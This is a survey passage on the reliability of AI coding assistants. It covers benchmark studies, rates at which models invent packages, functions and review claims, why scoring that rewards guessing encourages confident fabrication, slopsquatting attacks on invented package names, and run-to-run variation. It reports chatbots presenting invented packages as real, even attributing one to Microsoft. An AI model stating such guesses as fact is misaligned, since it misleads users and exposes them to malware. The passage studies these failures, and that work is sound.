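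### Similar wording and correct answers

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, compared two early models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2-7b, on 768 Stack Overflow questions, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The researchers say they studied the answers' reliability, but they measured how closely each answer resembled the accepted answer on Stack Overflow.

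They used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content receive similar numbers. If a and b are the embeddings of two answers, their cosine similarity is

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 0.642 and LLaMA-2-7b averaged 0.617, a statistically significant but small difference.

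An answer can score high and still be wrong. One user had a Java table that linked five colours to their codes, and wanted the names of the two colours whose codes were missing. LLaMA-2-7b's answer scored 0.89, but its program collected the missing codes instead of the names, so it would have returned two empty values. GPT-3.5-turbo's program was correct and scored 0.92, only 0.03 higher.

Another user asked how to export a PDF with a fillable text box from Power BI, a program for business reports. The accepted answer was that this could not be done. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly said the same but also suggested alternatives, and its answer scored only 0.10.

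Da Silva and colleagues then asked the two models to rate how similar the answers were in meaning. LLaMA-2-7b rated 7.4% of the answers as having low similarity, and GPT-3.5-turbo 22.1%. When one of the researchers rated a sample by hand, the figure was around 44%. The two models agreed hardly more than chance (0.02 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), and agreement between three runs of GPT-3.5-turbo was only 0.34. The researchers concluded that these ratings were too unstable to use.

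They also looked at the topics of the answers with the lowest and highest cosine similarity. For GPT-3.5-turbo, questions about frameworks and libraries (ready-made code that programmers build on) made up 39.6% of the low group and 23.7% of the high group. Questions about programming languages themselves made up 20.8% of the low group and 40.5% of the high group. LLaMA-2-7b showed a similar pattern. These percentages are not error rates, because the answers were grouped by similarity.

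Some individual cases suggest why libraries are harder. One user could not log out of a web application. The page ran at `localhost` while the server behind it used `127.0.0.1`. Both addresses refer to the same computer, but the browser treated them as different sites and did not save the login data properly. Part of the relevant code was behind a link that neither model could open, and both gave general advice about the setup and the sign-out options. Low-similarity answers more often came from questions with such links, although the numbers were small (10 against 2 for GPT-3.5-turbo).

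### Questions about code in a real project

RubberDuckBench, a test by Mohammed and colleagues, covers questions about code that depends on the rest of a project. Developers often ask such questions at work, whereas Stack Overflow questions usually make sense on their own.

The researchers drew their questions from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that other developers review. They first read 100 review comments each for Java, C++ and Python. Most were about style, small edits or what the program ought to do. Only 23% of the Java comments, 35% of the C++ ones and 49% of the Python ones required reasoning about how the code behaved.

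To find more comments of this kind, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 rewrite comments as questions and select the suitable ones. On average, 78% of its selections were suitable, compared with 39% for a keyword search. Three researchers had to agree on each question, and they took the first five suitable ones in each language. These 15 questions come from 13 popular open-source projects.

| Type of question | Number | What it asks about |
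|---|---|---|
| Library behaviour | 5 | What a library function does in this particular program |
| Project behaviour | 4 | What the project's own code does |
| Value | 4 | What value a variable can have |
| Performance | 2 | How efficient the code is |

Mohammed and colleagues put each question to 20 models three times and marked every reply by hand against their rubrics. The average score was 60.2%. Grok 4 scored highest at 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 (68.5%), GPT-5 (67.8%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (67.0%). Mistral Large scored lowest at 48.7%.

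Few replies earned full marks. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 each answered two questions completely correctly in all three runs, and no other model did so for more than one. Even when full marks were required in at least one run rather than all three, Grok 4 got only three questions right. The models ran at a temperature close to zero, so users of an ordinary chatbot might see more variation.

More expensive models did not give better answers. Claude Opus 4 cost about $0.60 to run and Grok 4 about $0.05. Of the models the researchers ran on their own hardware, the smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored highest, at 63.6%.

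The small number of questions limits what these scores can show. If all questions count equally, each is worth 6.7 percentage points. Only 5.0 points separate Grok 4 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came sixth, so a different result on a single question could have reversed their order. Asking each question three times reduces the effect of random variation between replies but does not make the questions more representative. In statistical tests, Grok 4 was clearly better than only the seven lowest-scoring models.

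The same caution applies to the breakdowns by language and type of behaviour. The models averaged 66.9% on Java, 63.2% on C++ and 50.4% on Python, and 19 of the 20 scored below their own average on Python. There were only five questions per language, so the Python questions may have been harder. Across the nine questions that compared library and project behaviour, models did better on library behaviour (63.7%) than on project behaviour (55.0%). This is plausible because a widely used library appears more often in training data than one project's internal code.

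The scores are for systems available in 2025. The developers of the leading models have since released newer versions, so the scores don't measure how well current models perform.

### Marking a sample answer

The rubric for the C++ question about `at` and square brackets shows how an answer can lose most of its marks while its statements about the language are all true. The question concerns this function from Mantid, a scientific software project:

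```cpp
std::string QtReflEventView::getTimeSlicingType() const {
  return m_sliceTypeStrMap.at(m_sliceType);
}
```

The `const` in the first line means the function must not change the object it belongs to, including the table where it looks up an entry.

Consider the following answer, which is invented:

> Yes, if the key is missing, `at` reports an error, while square brackets add a new, empty entry. `at` is better here because the slice type might not be in the table, and you would want to know.

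| Part of the rubric | Marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the two operations differ | 2 of 2 | The answer states that they do |
| Missing keys | 1 of 3 | It explains how each operation treats a missing key, but it loses 2 marks for implying that keys can be missing in this program |
| Use in a `const` function | 0 of 2 | It loses 1 mark for not mentioning `const` and 1 for not explaining that square brackets are not allowed there |
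| Total | 3 of 7 | 43% |

The rubric does not specify whether the one-mark deduction for not mentioning that keys cannot be missing is added to the two marks lost here. The possible deductions for missing keys add up to four marks, but only three are available, so the larger deduction is assumed to replace the smaller one in the table. If both applied, the total would be 2 of 7.

The answer recommends the right operation for the wrong reason. A developer who knew that no key could be missing might conclude that square brackets would work equally well, but the program would not compile with them.

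An answer with full marks can be just as short:

> Yes. This function is `const`, so it cannot use square brackets, which add an entry if the key is missing. `at` only reads the table and reports an error if the key is missing, which cannot happen here because the table always contains the slice type.

To write this answer, a chatbot has to apply the rules of C++, account for the word `const`, and determine from the rest of the project which keys the table contains.

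### Conversations about a whole project

A developer can also correct a chatbot that misunderstands the question. *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could solve a problem over several turns. The researchers collected 3,286 questions that users had posted on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, and ran a selection of them as simulated conversations. One language model plays the user, and the model under test can read the project's files and run commands, which makes it a coding agent in the sense used here. A conversation ends when the simulated user is satisfied or after ten turns, and a third model then judges the result.

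In one case, a user wanted to change the network ports of an application and its bundled proxy to avoid conflicts with other programs. A correct answer had to explain how to change the application's port and that the proxy's port needed no change because it was only used internally. GPT-4.1 mini gave a complete solution, but Claude Haiku 3.5 did not give clear guidance on the proxy.

GPT-4.1 mini did best of the six models in the main test. It fully solved 29.1% of the problems from popular projects of any age and gave partially correct answers to another 36.9%. For recent projects, the figures were 16.5% and 30.4%. Its successful conversations about recent projects averaged 2.9 turns and its failed ones 5.7, so further turns often did not lead to a solution.

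Kim and colleagues also tested three versions of Claude Sonnet on a subset of 149 problems. Versions 4 and 4.5 each solved 18 (12.1%), and version 3.7 solved 12. The published verdicts for the three versions are slightly incomplete, adding up to 148, 148 and 144 instead of 149.

These percentages depend on an automatic judge that is strict and imperfect. When a problem comes with a software environment, the judge must mark an answer incorrect if the solution fails to run there, even if the explanation is sound. Two software engineers who marked 310 replies agreed with each other on 78% of their judgments, while the judge agreed with them on 66% on average. A language model also wrote the conditions that a correct answer had to meet. Human reviewers found 86.3% of these conditions accurate but only 65.7% complete, so the judge could also have passed answers that left out something the user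 needed.

A newer study had higher scores on a different set of problems. *ReConMem* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system that selects the relevant parts of a long conversation and of the project's code. With it, the model solved 27.6% of 268 problems, compared with 23.5% when it received the full conversation history, a difference of 11 problems. The study compares ways of handling memory, so the improvement is not evidence that newer models answer better.

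The rise from 12.1% to 27.6% does not show progress between the two studies, because Yang and colleagues used a later collection of problems and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the simulated user and the judge. Their model could read and search the project's files but not change them. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes yet another version of the verified set, with 135 problems. CodeAssistBench scores are comparable only if the studies used the same version and the same judge.

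### Why the scores do not form a trend

It is tempting to arrange these results by date and read off how quickly chatbots have improved. The figures measure different things, however.

| Study | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Answer a Stack Overflow question | Answers without any error | 48% |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Answer a Stack Overflow question | Average similarity to the accepted answer | 0.64 |
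| Mohammed and colleagues | Answer a question about project code | Share of rubric marks | 69% |
| | | Questions with full marks in every run | 13% |
| Ejaz and colleagues | Judge a definition | Average of the two success rates | 69% |
| Kim and colleagues | Solve a user's problem in conversation | Problems fully solved | 12% |

Every result except Kabir and colleagues' is for the best model in its study, and Kim and colleagues' figure comes from the 149 problems.

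The differences between the 48%, 13% and 12% figures don't reflect a change in the models, because the questions became harder and the marking changed at the same time. Plotted in order, the figures would suggest that chatbots had become much worse since 2023. Replacing the 13% with the 69% from the same replies would suggest a large improvement followed by a steep drop, which wouldn't reflect a change in the models either.

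Results for a single model differ just as widely. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (Garousi, 2025) reviews published error rates for ChatGPT and lists two for GPT-3.5: about 18% on Python programming tests and 52% on Stack Overflow questions. Since the model is the same, the gap comes from the tasks and how researchers marked the answers. The Python tests check only the code, while Kabir and colleagues also marked the explanations in the Stack Overflow answers.

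Pooling such figures can also change what they appear to mean. Garousi summarises the evidence as showing error rates above 50% for complex debugging. The 52% figure matches Kabir and colleagues' result, but only a third of their questions were about debugging, and they did not select questions for complexity.

To measure progress, researchers need to give old and new models the same questions, with the same tools and the same marking. Some of these studies make such comparisons, but with small samples and only a few neighbouring versions. In CodeAssistBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 each solved six more problems than version 3.7. In RubberDuckBench, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.5 points lower than its predecessor, a difference of less than one question. When Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of the questions that GPT-3.5 had failed, its remaining errors followed the same pattern.

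## Finding invented packages, functions and references

Some factual errors are references to software that does not exist. A program can look up thousands of names a day to find them, but a simple checker can mistake correct code for an invention. It can also miss an invented package if someone has created a real one with that name since the chatbot gave its answer.

### What chatbots invent

Hallucination, in the narrow sense, means invented content. In answers about code, this may be a package, a function, a parameter, a link or a claim about the user's own project. A package is ready-made code that programmers download with a single command from a registry, a public catalogue that anyone can add to. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

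In the table below, the package and the link come from real replies reported in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). The function and the parameter are illustrations from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The claim about a user's project comes from *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic code review.

| Invention | Example | What is really there |
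|---|---|---|
| Package | `require('@opentelemetry/auto')` | Other packages under the name `@opentelemetry`, but not this one |
| Function | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | `pandas.read_json("data.jsonl", lines=True)` |
| Parameter | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The function `json.loads`, which has no such option |
| Link | A link to the npm page of `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` | No such package on npm |
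| Behaviour of the user's project | A warning that a code change allows SQL injection | A change that contains no SQL |

Python stops with an error when it reaches an invented function or parameter, and an invented link doesn't work. Installing an invented package also fails, unless somebody has since registered the name. A false claim about the user's project is harder to notice, because there is nothing to run.

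SQL injection is an attack in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. The change in the last example only made a program look up a user in the background instead of waiting for the result. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues count a review comment as hallucinated unless the code change directly supports every claim in it. An unsupported claim can still be true, since the function that looks up the user might build an unsafe command elsewhere in the project. The comment is a hallucination because it presents a guess as something visible in the code. To detect hallucinated comments, the researchers asked a language model to compare each comment with the code change. In the best configuration, 85% of the comments the model flagged were hallucinated, and it flagged 85% of all hallucinated comments.

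In the programming language Go, a package's name is usually the web address of its code, so an invented address is also an invented package. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined Go installation commands and found that more than half of the github.com addresses from a small, compressed model did not exist. The model tended to get the website right but the rest of the address wrong.

### Why models guess

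*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading explanation of hallucination, covering the initial training on large amounts of text and the later training and scoring.

During the first training, a model learns patterns. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words. A stranger's birthday follows none, and a model that has not seen the date, or has seen it only once, has little to go on. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by imagining a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. The model's own probabilities decide which statements it classes as valid. They prove that

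err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_test is the share of test statements that it misclassifies, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data at the cut-off between the two classes. When a question has many wrong answers and few right ones, |V| / |E| is small, and ordinary training keeps δ small. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test statements will then produce errors at least about 20% of the time. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

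For facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it states. The reasoning comes from a statistical method of Alan Turing's that uses the number of things seen once to estimate how many remain unseen.

Names in software are partly regular and partly arbitrary, so a model can easily invent plausible ones. The pandas library has functions called `read_csv`, `read_json` and `read_excel`. The name `read_jsonl` fits the pattern, but no such function exists, and a model can avoid inventing it only if it has learned this exception. Gao and colleagues expect more hallucinations about private code because the model has seen little or none of it.

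The bound applies only to a model's state right after its first training. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable, because a program could answer from a database of known facts and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that released models still guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a user asks for a package that reads a rare file format, and the model can offer a name with a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and replying "I don't know" scores 0.

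Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". One is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and passes if the repaired program passes its tests. A repair that calls an invented function scores 0, and so does an admission that the model cannot solve the problem.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

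p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. The 30% guess would then earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model would do better to admit that it does not know.

The same researchers tested part of this account in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer whenever the two replies disagreed. Every model then gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, so all four would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The experiment confirms that such scoring favours guessing, but it does not measure how much of what released chatbots invent is due to the scoring.

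Models sometimes decline to answer instead of inventing details. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some made up. The models tended to decline questions about the made-up items and invented details more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure real items leave just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess.

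Requests for code can turn out differently from requests about made-up paintings. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a user with a deadline who asks for help with an npm package that does not exist. Of 17 models, 16 answered as if it did. One supplied an installation command, a usage example, a list of settings and a security tip. This was a single request, so the result is not a general rate. The package's name was made of words common in real package names, so it may resemble a model's training data more than a made-up painting does.

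### Package inventions in 2024 and 2026

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls an invention "induced" if the user's question already contains the false name, and "natural" if the model introduces it. Most measurements are of natural inventions.

The usual baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues of 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. According to Churilov, they generated 576,000 code samples, in which 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models (which anyone can download and run) were to packages that did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. The figures are for models that developers have long since replaced.

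Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with five newer models and the same questions, of which 20,163 came from Stack Overflow and 19,806 from language models. Half the questions were about Python and half about JavaScript. Each model answered each question once, giving 199,840 replies. The figures below come from the November 2026 version of the study, which replaces all earlier versions.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Replies with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
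|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

The rates per reply are lower than the rates per mention because many replies mention no package. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times, which was 3.63% of its package mentions. This implies about 30,200 mentions in 39,969 replies.

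GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per reply. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and a reply without code cannot contain an invented package. Among replies with usable code, its rate rises to 3.1%, higher than that of Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its results may differ at other settings.

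All five models fall between the best result of the 2024 study (3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo) and its average for commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer an outlier. The leading open models have therefore improved a great deal since 2024, while the best commercial rate has hardly changed. The comparison is inexact because Churilov removed false alarms that the 2024 method may have counted, and because the questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

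Smaller open models still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). On average, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist.

The five models invented package names more often in Python (4.4% to 6.0% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%), the opposite of what the 2024 study found. Churilov suggests that Python's package names are harder to guess because they follow several styles and often differ from the names used in code. About 5% of mentions were invented when language models wrote the questions, compared with 2% to 3% when the questions came from Stack Overflow.

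### Checking whether a package exists

Churilov's procedure has four steps.

1. A program collects package names from the replies. It looks for the commands `pip install` and `npm install`, and for the import statements with which a program loads a package.
2. It discards anything that cannot be an invented package. This covers stray text, modules that come with Python or Node.js (the usual system for running JavaScript outside a browser), names that the registries would reject, and correct import names of real packages.
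3. It looks up each remaining name in the live registry in two different ways, and repeats both at least 12 hours later. A name counts as absent only if all four lookups fail to find it. Names with conflicting or unclear results go into a separate "unknown" group.
4. If the package exists, the program compares its creation date with the date of the reply. A package that already existed was a correct suggestion. If somebody created it afterwards, the model had invented the name and it was registered later.

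An earlier version of the study relied on 2025 lists of package names. Those lists lacked packages created between then and the test, so some correct suggestions were mistaken for inventions. The new procedure removed about a third of the names the old one had flagged.

| Step | PyPI names | npm names |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the earlier method | 2,299 | 1,146 |
| Stray text | −313 | −383 |
| Names that the registry would reject | −81 | −150 |
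| Import names of real packages | −54 | not applied |
| Packages that existed before the reply | −84 | −77 |
| Unknown | −21 | 0 |
| Invented | 1,746 | 536 |

Step 4 depends on the definition of an invented package. *Importing Phantoms* also counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training cutoff, because the model could not have learned about it. If a model's training data end in January, somebody registers a package in March, and the model names it in April, Churilov would count the suggestion as correct and *Importing Phantoms* would count it as a hallucination. Churilov's definition tests whether the install command would have found a package, while the other tests whether the model could have known about it.

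### Correct imports counted as inventions

Import names caused the largest error in the earlier figures. Many Python packages have one name in the registry and another in code. To use PyYAML, for example, which reads a common format for settings files, a programmer installs and imports it like this:

```python
# in the terminal: pip install pyyaml
import yaml
```

A Python package's import name can differ from its registry name. For example, code uses `import yaml` to load the package installed with `pip install pyyaml`. A checker that looks up `yaml` in the registry and doesn't find it will wrongly report the package as invented. Churilov therefore uses a public list that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages. A name that appears only in import statements does not count as invented if the list links it to a real package. A name that also appears in an install command may still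 count as invented, because `pip install yaml` would fetch whatever somebody had registered under that name.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new procedure reduced the number of mentions counted as invented from 1,394 to 1,098, and the rate from 4.62% to 3.63%. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Import names were the largest correction for all five models, although there were only 54 different ones. Correct names of popular packages come up often, so counting even a few of them as invented can inflate a rate considerably.

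Modules that come with the programming language cause a similar error because they need no installation and so are absent from the registry's package list. In the study of eight smaller models, correcting for them lowered the measured invention rate for Python from 32.3% to 24.7%. Churilov applied the same correction and found nothing to remove, which shows that the size of such errors depends on how a program collects the names.

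The corrected figures are still approximate. The list of import names leaves out rarer packages, so the program still counts some correct imports as inventions. It can also miss invented packages, because it reads only the first package after `pip install` and none in other kinds of install command.

### Names that several models invent

The five models had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An earlier version of the study reported 127, but 26 of those were correct imports. Just over half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of a real package.

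These 104 names are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names that the models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave real users' requests to several newer models and found mainly one-off inventions. That fits Churilov's data in part, since most of the invented names there are rare, but a small number come up repeatedly.

Churilov suggests two reasons why different models produce the same name. The models learn from many of the same web pages, some of which refer to packages by informal names, and they extend the same naming habits too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, includes a module called `@ember/service` that code can import, but npm has no separate package of that name. Four of the 104 names are of this type. Churilov's correction for import names covers only Python, so some of these four may come from correct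 import lines.

### Registrations and malware

Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can publish harmful software under a name that chatbots tend to invent and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The purpose of most of the others is unknown, since researchers and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, but the registries had already taken those packages down.

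The list of names shared by all five models became public by accident in April 2026 and stayed online until November. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the comparison was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10%.

A successful installation does not prove that a package is genuine. The chatbot's reply may also discourage the reader from checking. For example, in *Refusing the Impossible*, the model with the lowest hallucination rate attributed a non-existent package to Microsoft. The package was supposed to clean up text submitted by users, which a website's security can depend on.

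### Counting more than packages

A reply can name only real packages and still invent a function or misdescribe the user's code. Two studies that count more kinds of fault than invented packages report much higher rates.

Mohammed and colleagues count any incorrect or fabricated information as a hallucination, and on average their 20 models hallucinated on 58.3% of the RubberDuckBench questions. An answer that wrongly implies that a key could be missing from a table counts, even if every function it mentions exists. Grok 4 hallucinated on the fewest questions, 6 of 15 (40%). OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 10 (67%), although its overall score was among the best. Mohammed and colleagues do not explain how they combined each model's three answers to a question into a single verdict. If one false answer out of three was enough, the rate for a single answer would be lower than 58.3%.

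DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 each hallucinated on 7 questions, fewer than most models. They still scored below the leaders because they lost more marks for leaving things out. A model can avoid false statements by saying less, so a hallucination count should be read alongside a measure of completeness.

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 200 opening questions about code in Python, R, Scala and Elixir. A language model playing the user generates two follow-up questions for each, which gives 600 replies per tested model. A second language model, with access to web search, flags any reply that contains an invented installation command, import or function call.

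| Model | Flagged replies, all languages | Python | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 29.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 36.8% | 22.7% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 32.2% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and web search | 15.8% | 11.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 52.0% | 67.3% |
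| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 74.6% | 59.7% | 85.3% |

Most models did best on Python, the most widely used of the four languages. This fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, since facts about a popular language appear more often in training data. Web search halved the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning but did not help Claude Opus 4.5. Invented function calls were more common than invented packages. Fan and colleagues suggest that function names appear all over the web, whereas details of how the functions behave usually appear only in full source texts.

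Some of the questions seem likely to prompt invented answers. One is a request for five Scala libraries that use a particular method to keep a group of servers synchronized. A model that can name only three real ones must either give a shorter list or make up two more. Follow-up questions were usually narrower, and the rate of invention fell as the conversations went on.

Fan and colleagues also instructed the judge to flag false claims about how a function behaves, so the figures include some errors that involve no invented name. They compared their automatic judging with human decisions only for research and legal questions, which they judged by a different procedure, so the judge's error rate on code is unknown.

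### Why 4% and 58% are compatible

The package rates and the broader rates differ in what they count and in what they divide it by.

| Study | What counts | Percentage of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churilov | A package that does not exist | Package mentions | 3.6–5.0% |
| Churilov | At least one such package | Replies | 2.2–3.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | At least one invented installation command, import or function call, or a false claim about behaviour | Replies | 26–75% without web search |
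| Mohammed and colleagues | Any incorrect or fabricated information | Questions | 58.3% on average |

One chatbot could produce both kinds of figure. Suppose it gives ten replies that mention 50 packages, and two of the packages, both in the same reply, do not exist. Six of the replies, including that one, make at least one false statement about the software. The chatbot has then invented 4% of its package mentions, while 10% of its replies contain an invented package and 60% contain false information.

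Churilov's study and HalluHard both tested Claude Haiku 4.5. For Python questions, Churilov found an invented package in 4.2% of its replies, whereas Fan and colleagues' judge flagged 52.0% in HalluHard. HalluHard's questions were harder, and its judge looked for more kinds of fault. The two studies may also have used different reasoning settings. The unit of counting cannot explain the gap, because both figures are shares of replies.

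The two rates are not interchangeable. Someone about to run an install command needs to know how often the named package does not exist, while RubberDuckBench's rate is more relevant to someone relying on an explanation of their own code.

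## Comparing an answer with human answers and with repeated runs

Checking every claim in an answer takes time. A quicker way to look for errors is to compare the answer with a human answer, with a second reply to the same question, or with the rest of the conversation. Researchers call a mismatch in any of these comparisons an "inconsistency", but some mismatches are much better evidence of an error than others.

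| Kind of inconsistency | What differs | Is it a sign of an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency with the accepted answer | The chatbot's answer and the human one | Only weakly, because many problems have several solutions |
| Run-to-run variation | Replies to the same question in separate chats | Only if the replies make incompatible claims or their code behaves differently |
| Self-contradiction | Parts of one answer or conversation | Yes, because contradictory statements about the same thing cannot both be true |

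In the fruit basket example, one reply might change the default list to `None`, while another has the caller supply a new list every time. Both work. But if two replies differ on whether Python creates the default list once or on every call, one of them is wrong, and the mismatch alone does not show which.

### Differences from the accepted answer

Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the accepted answer, and divided the inconsistencies into five types. The percentages below are probably shares of the inconsistent answers, by analogy with the error types, and the numbers of answers are estimates that assume this.

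| Type | Share of inconsistent answers | Answers with this difference | Answers with an error of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 67% | about 270 | about 145 |
| Code | 55% | about 222 | about 75 |
| Factual | 44% | about 177 | about 97 |
| Number of solutions | 42% | about 169 | not an error type |
| Terminology | 6% | about 24 | about 32 |

Code differences were about three times as common as code errors, so most answers with different code had no code error. But terminology differences were less common than terminology errors, so comparison with the accepted answer must have missed some wrong terms, perhaps because the human answer did not use them.

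Learning that a ChatGPT answer differs from the accepted human answer raises the chance that it contains an error from 52% to 67% at most. Overall, 52% of the answers contained an error and 78% were inconsistent with the accepted one, so even if every answer with an error were also inconsistent, only 52/78, or 67%, of the inconsistent answers would contain an error. ChatGPT made fewer errors on the most viewed questions than on the least viewed, but its answers differed from the human ones about equally often (79% and 75%).

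Inconsistency was most common for debugging questions (83%), followed by how-to questions (79%) and conceptual questions (72%). Unlike the differences in error rates, these were statistically significant. Almost half of the correct debugging answers used different logic or a different function or library from the human answer but produced the same output. For example, this version of the fruit basket function also fixes the beginner's problem:

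```python
def add(item, basket=[]):
    return basket + [item]
```

The plus sign creates a new list, so the default list stays empty and the second call returns only the pear. However, if a caller passes in their own list, this version leaves it unchanged, whereas the original added the item to it. Two solutions can therefore behave the same on the user's example but differently on other inputs.

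In the 2026 study of hardware questions by Hu and colleagues, engineers judged that 50.7% of the model answers fully covered the accepted answer, 41.3% covered part of it and 7.7% missed it completely. The last two groups make up the 49.0% mentioned earlier, so most of those answers were partly right. Agreement was lowest for requests for new code and next lowest for debugging questions.

### Why the same question gets different answers

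Before each token, the model gives every possible token i a score zᵢ. The software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the earlier probabilities for the word after `git` (0.90 for `reset` and 0.04 for the invented `delete`) apply at a temperature of 1, and `restore` has the remaining 0.06. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the chance of `delete` falls from 4% to about 0.2%. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that in theory this always gives the same reply.

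In practice the reply can still vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps matters:

```python
print((0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3)   # 0.6000000000000001
print(0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3))   # 0.6
```

The chips that run language models perform many additions at once, and the order can change from one run to the next. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks highest. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer can then change too.

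Rounding is only one of the explanations that Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. Another is that some models pass each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and which sub-networks are chosen may depend on other users' requests that the computer is processing at the same time. They describe the cause as still controversial. Users of some models cannot try a temperature of zero. GPT-5, for example, does not let them set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

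In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) incidentally tested how much results vary between runs when they put the same 542 opening requests to DeepSeek-V3 four times at a temperature of zero. Its code passed an average of 87.6%, 91.2%, 91.1% and 90.5% of the tests. The researchers attribute the differences to variation in the online service, but the last three figures are close together, so a change to the service after the first run could also explain the differences. Llama 3.1, which they ran on their own computer, scored 76.1% all four times.

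### How much repeated answers differ

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming problems from three collections five times and ran the resulting programs on the same tests. The table shows the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs.

| Collection | Problems | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.8% | 43.6% |
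| APPS | 500 | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.6% | 18.3% |

This measure is strict, because if four programs are identical and the fifth crashes on every test, the problem counts as having no agreement. On HumanEval, all five programs agreed on an average of 39% of the tests, but any two agreed on 67%. More worryingly, for 39.6% of the HumanEval problems, one program passed every test and another passed none, so a user who asked once could have received either.

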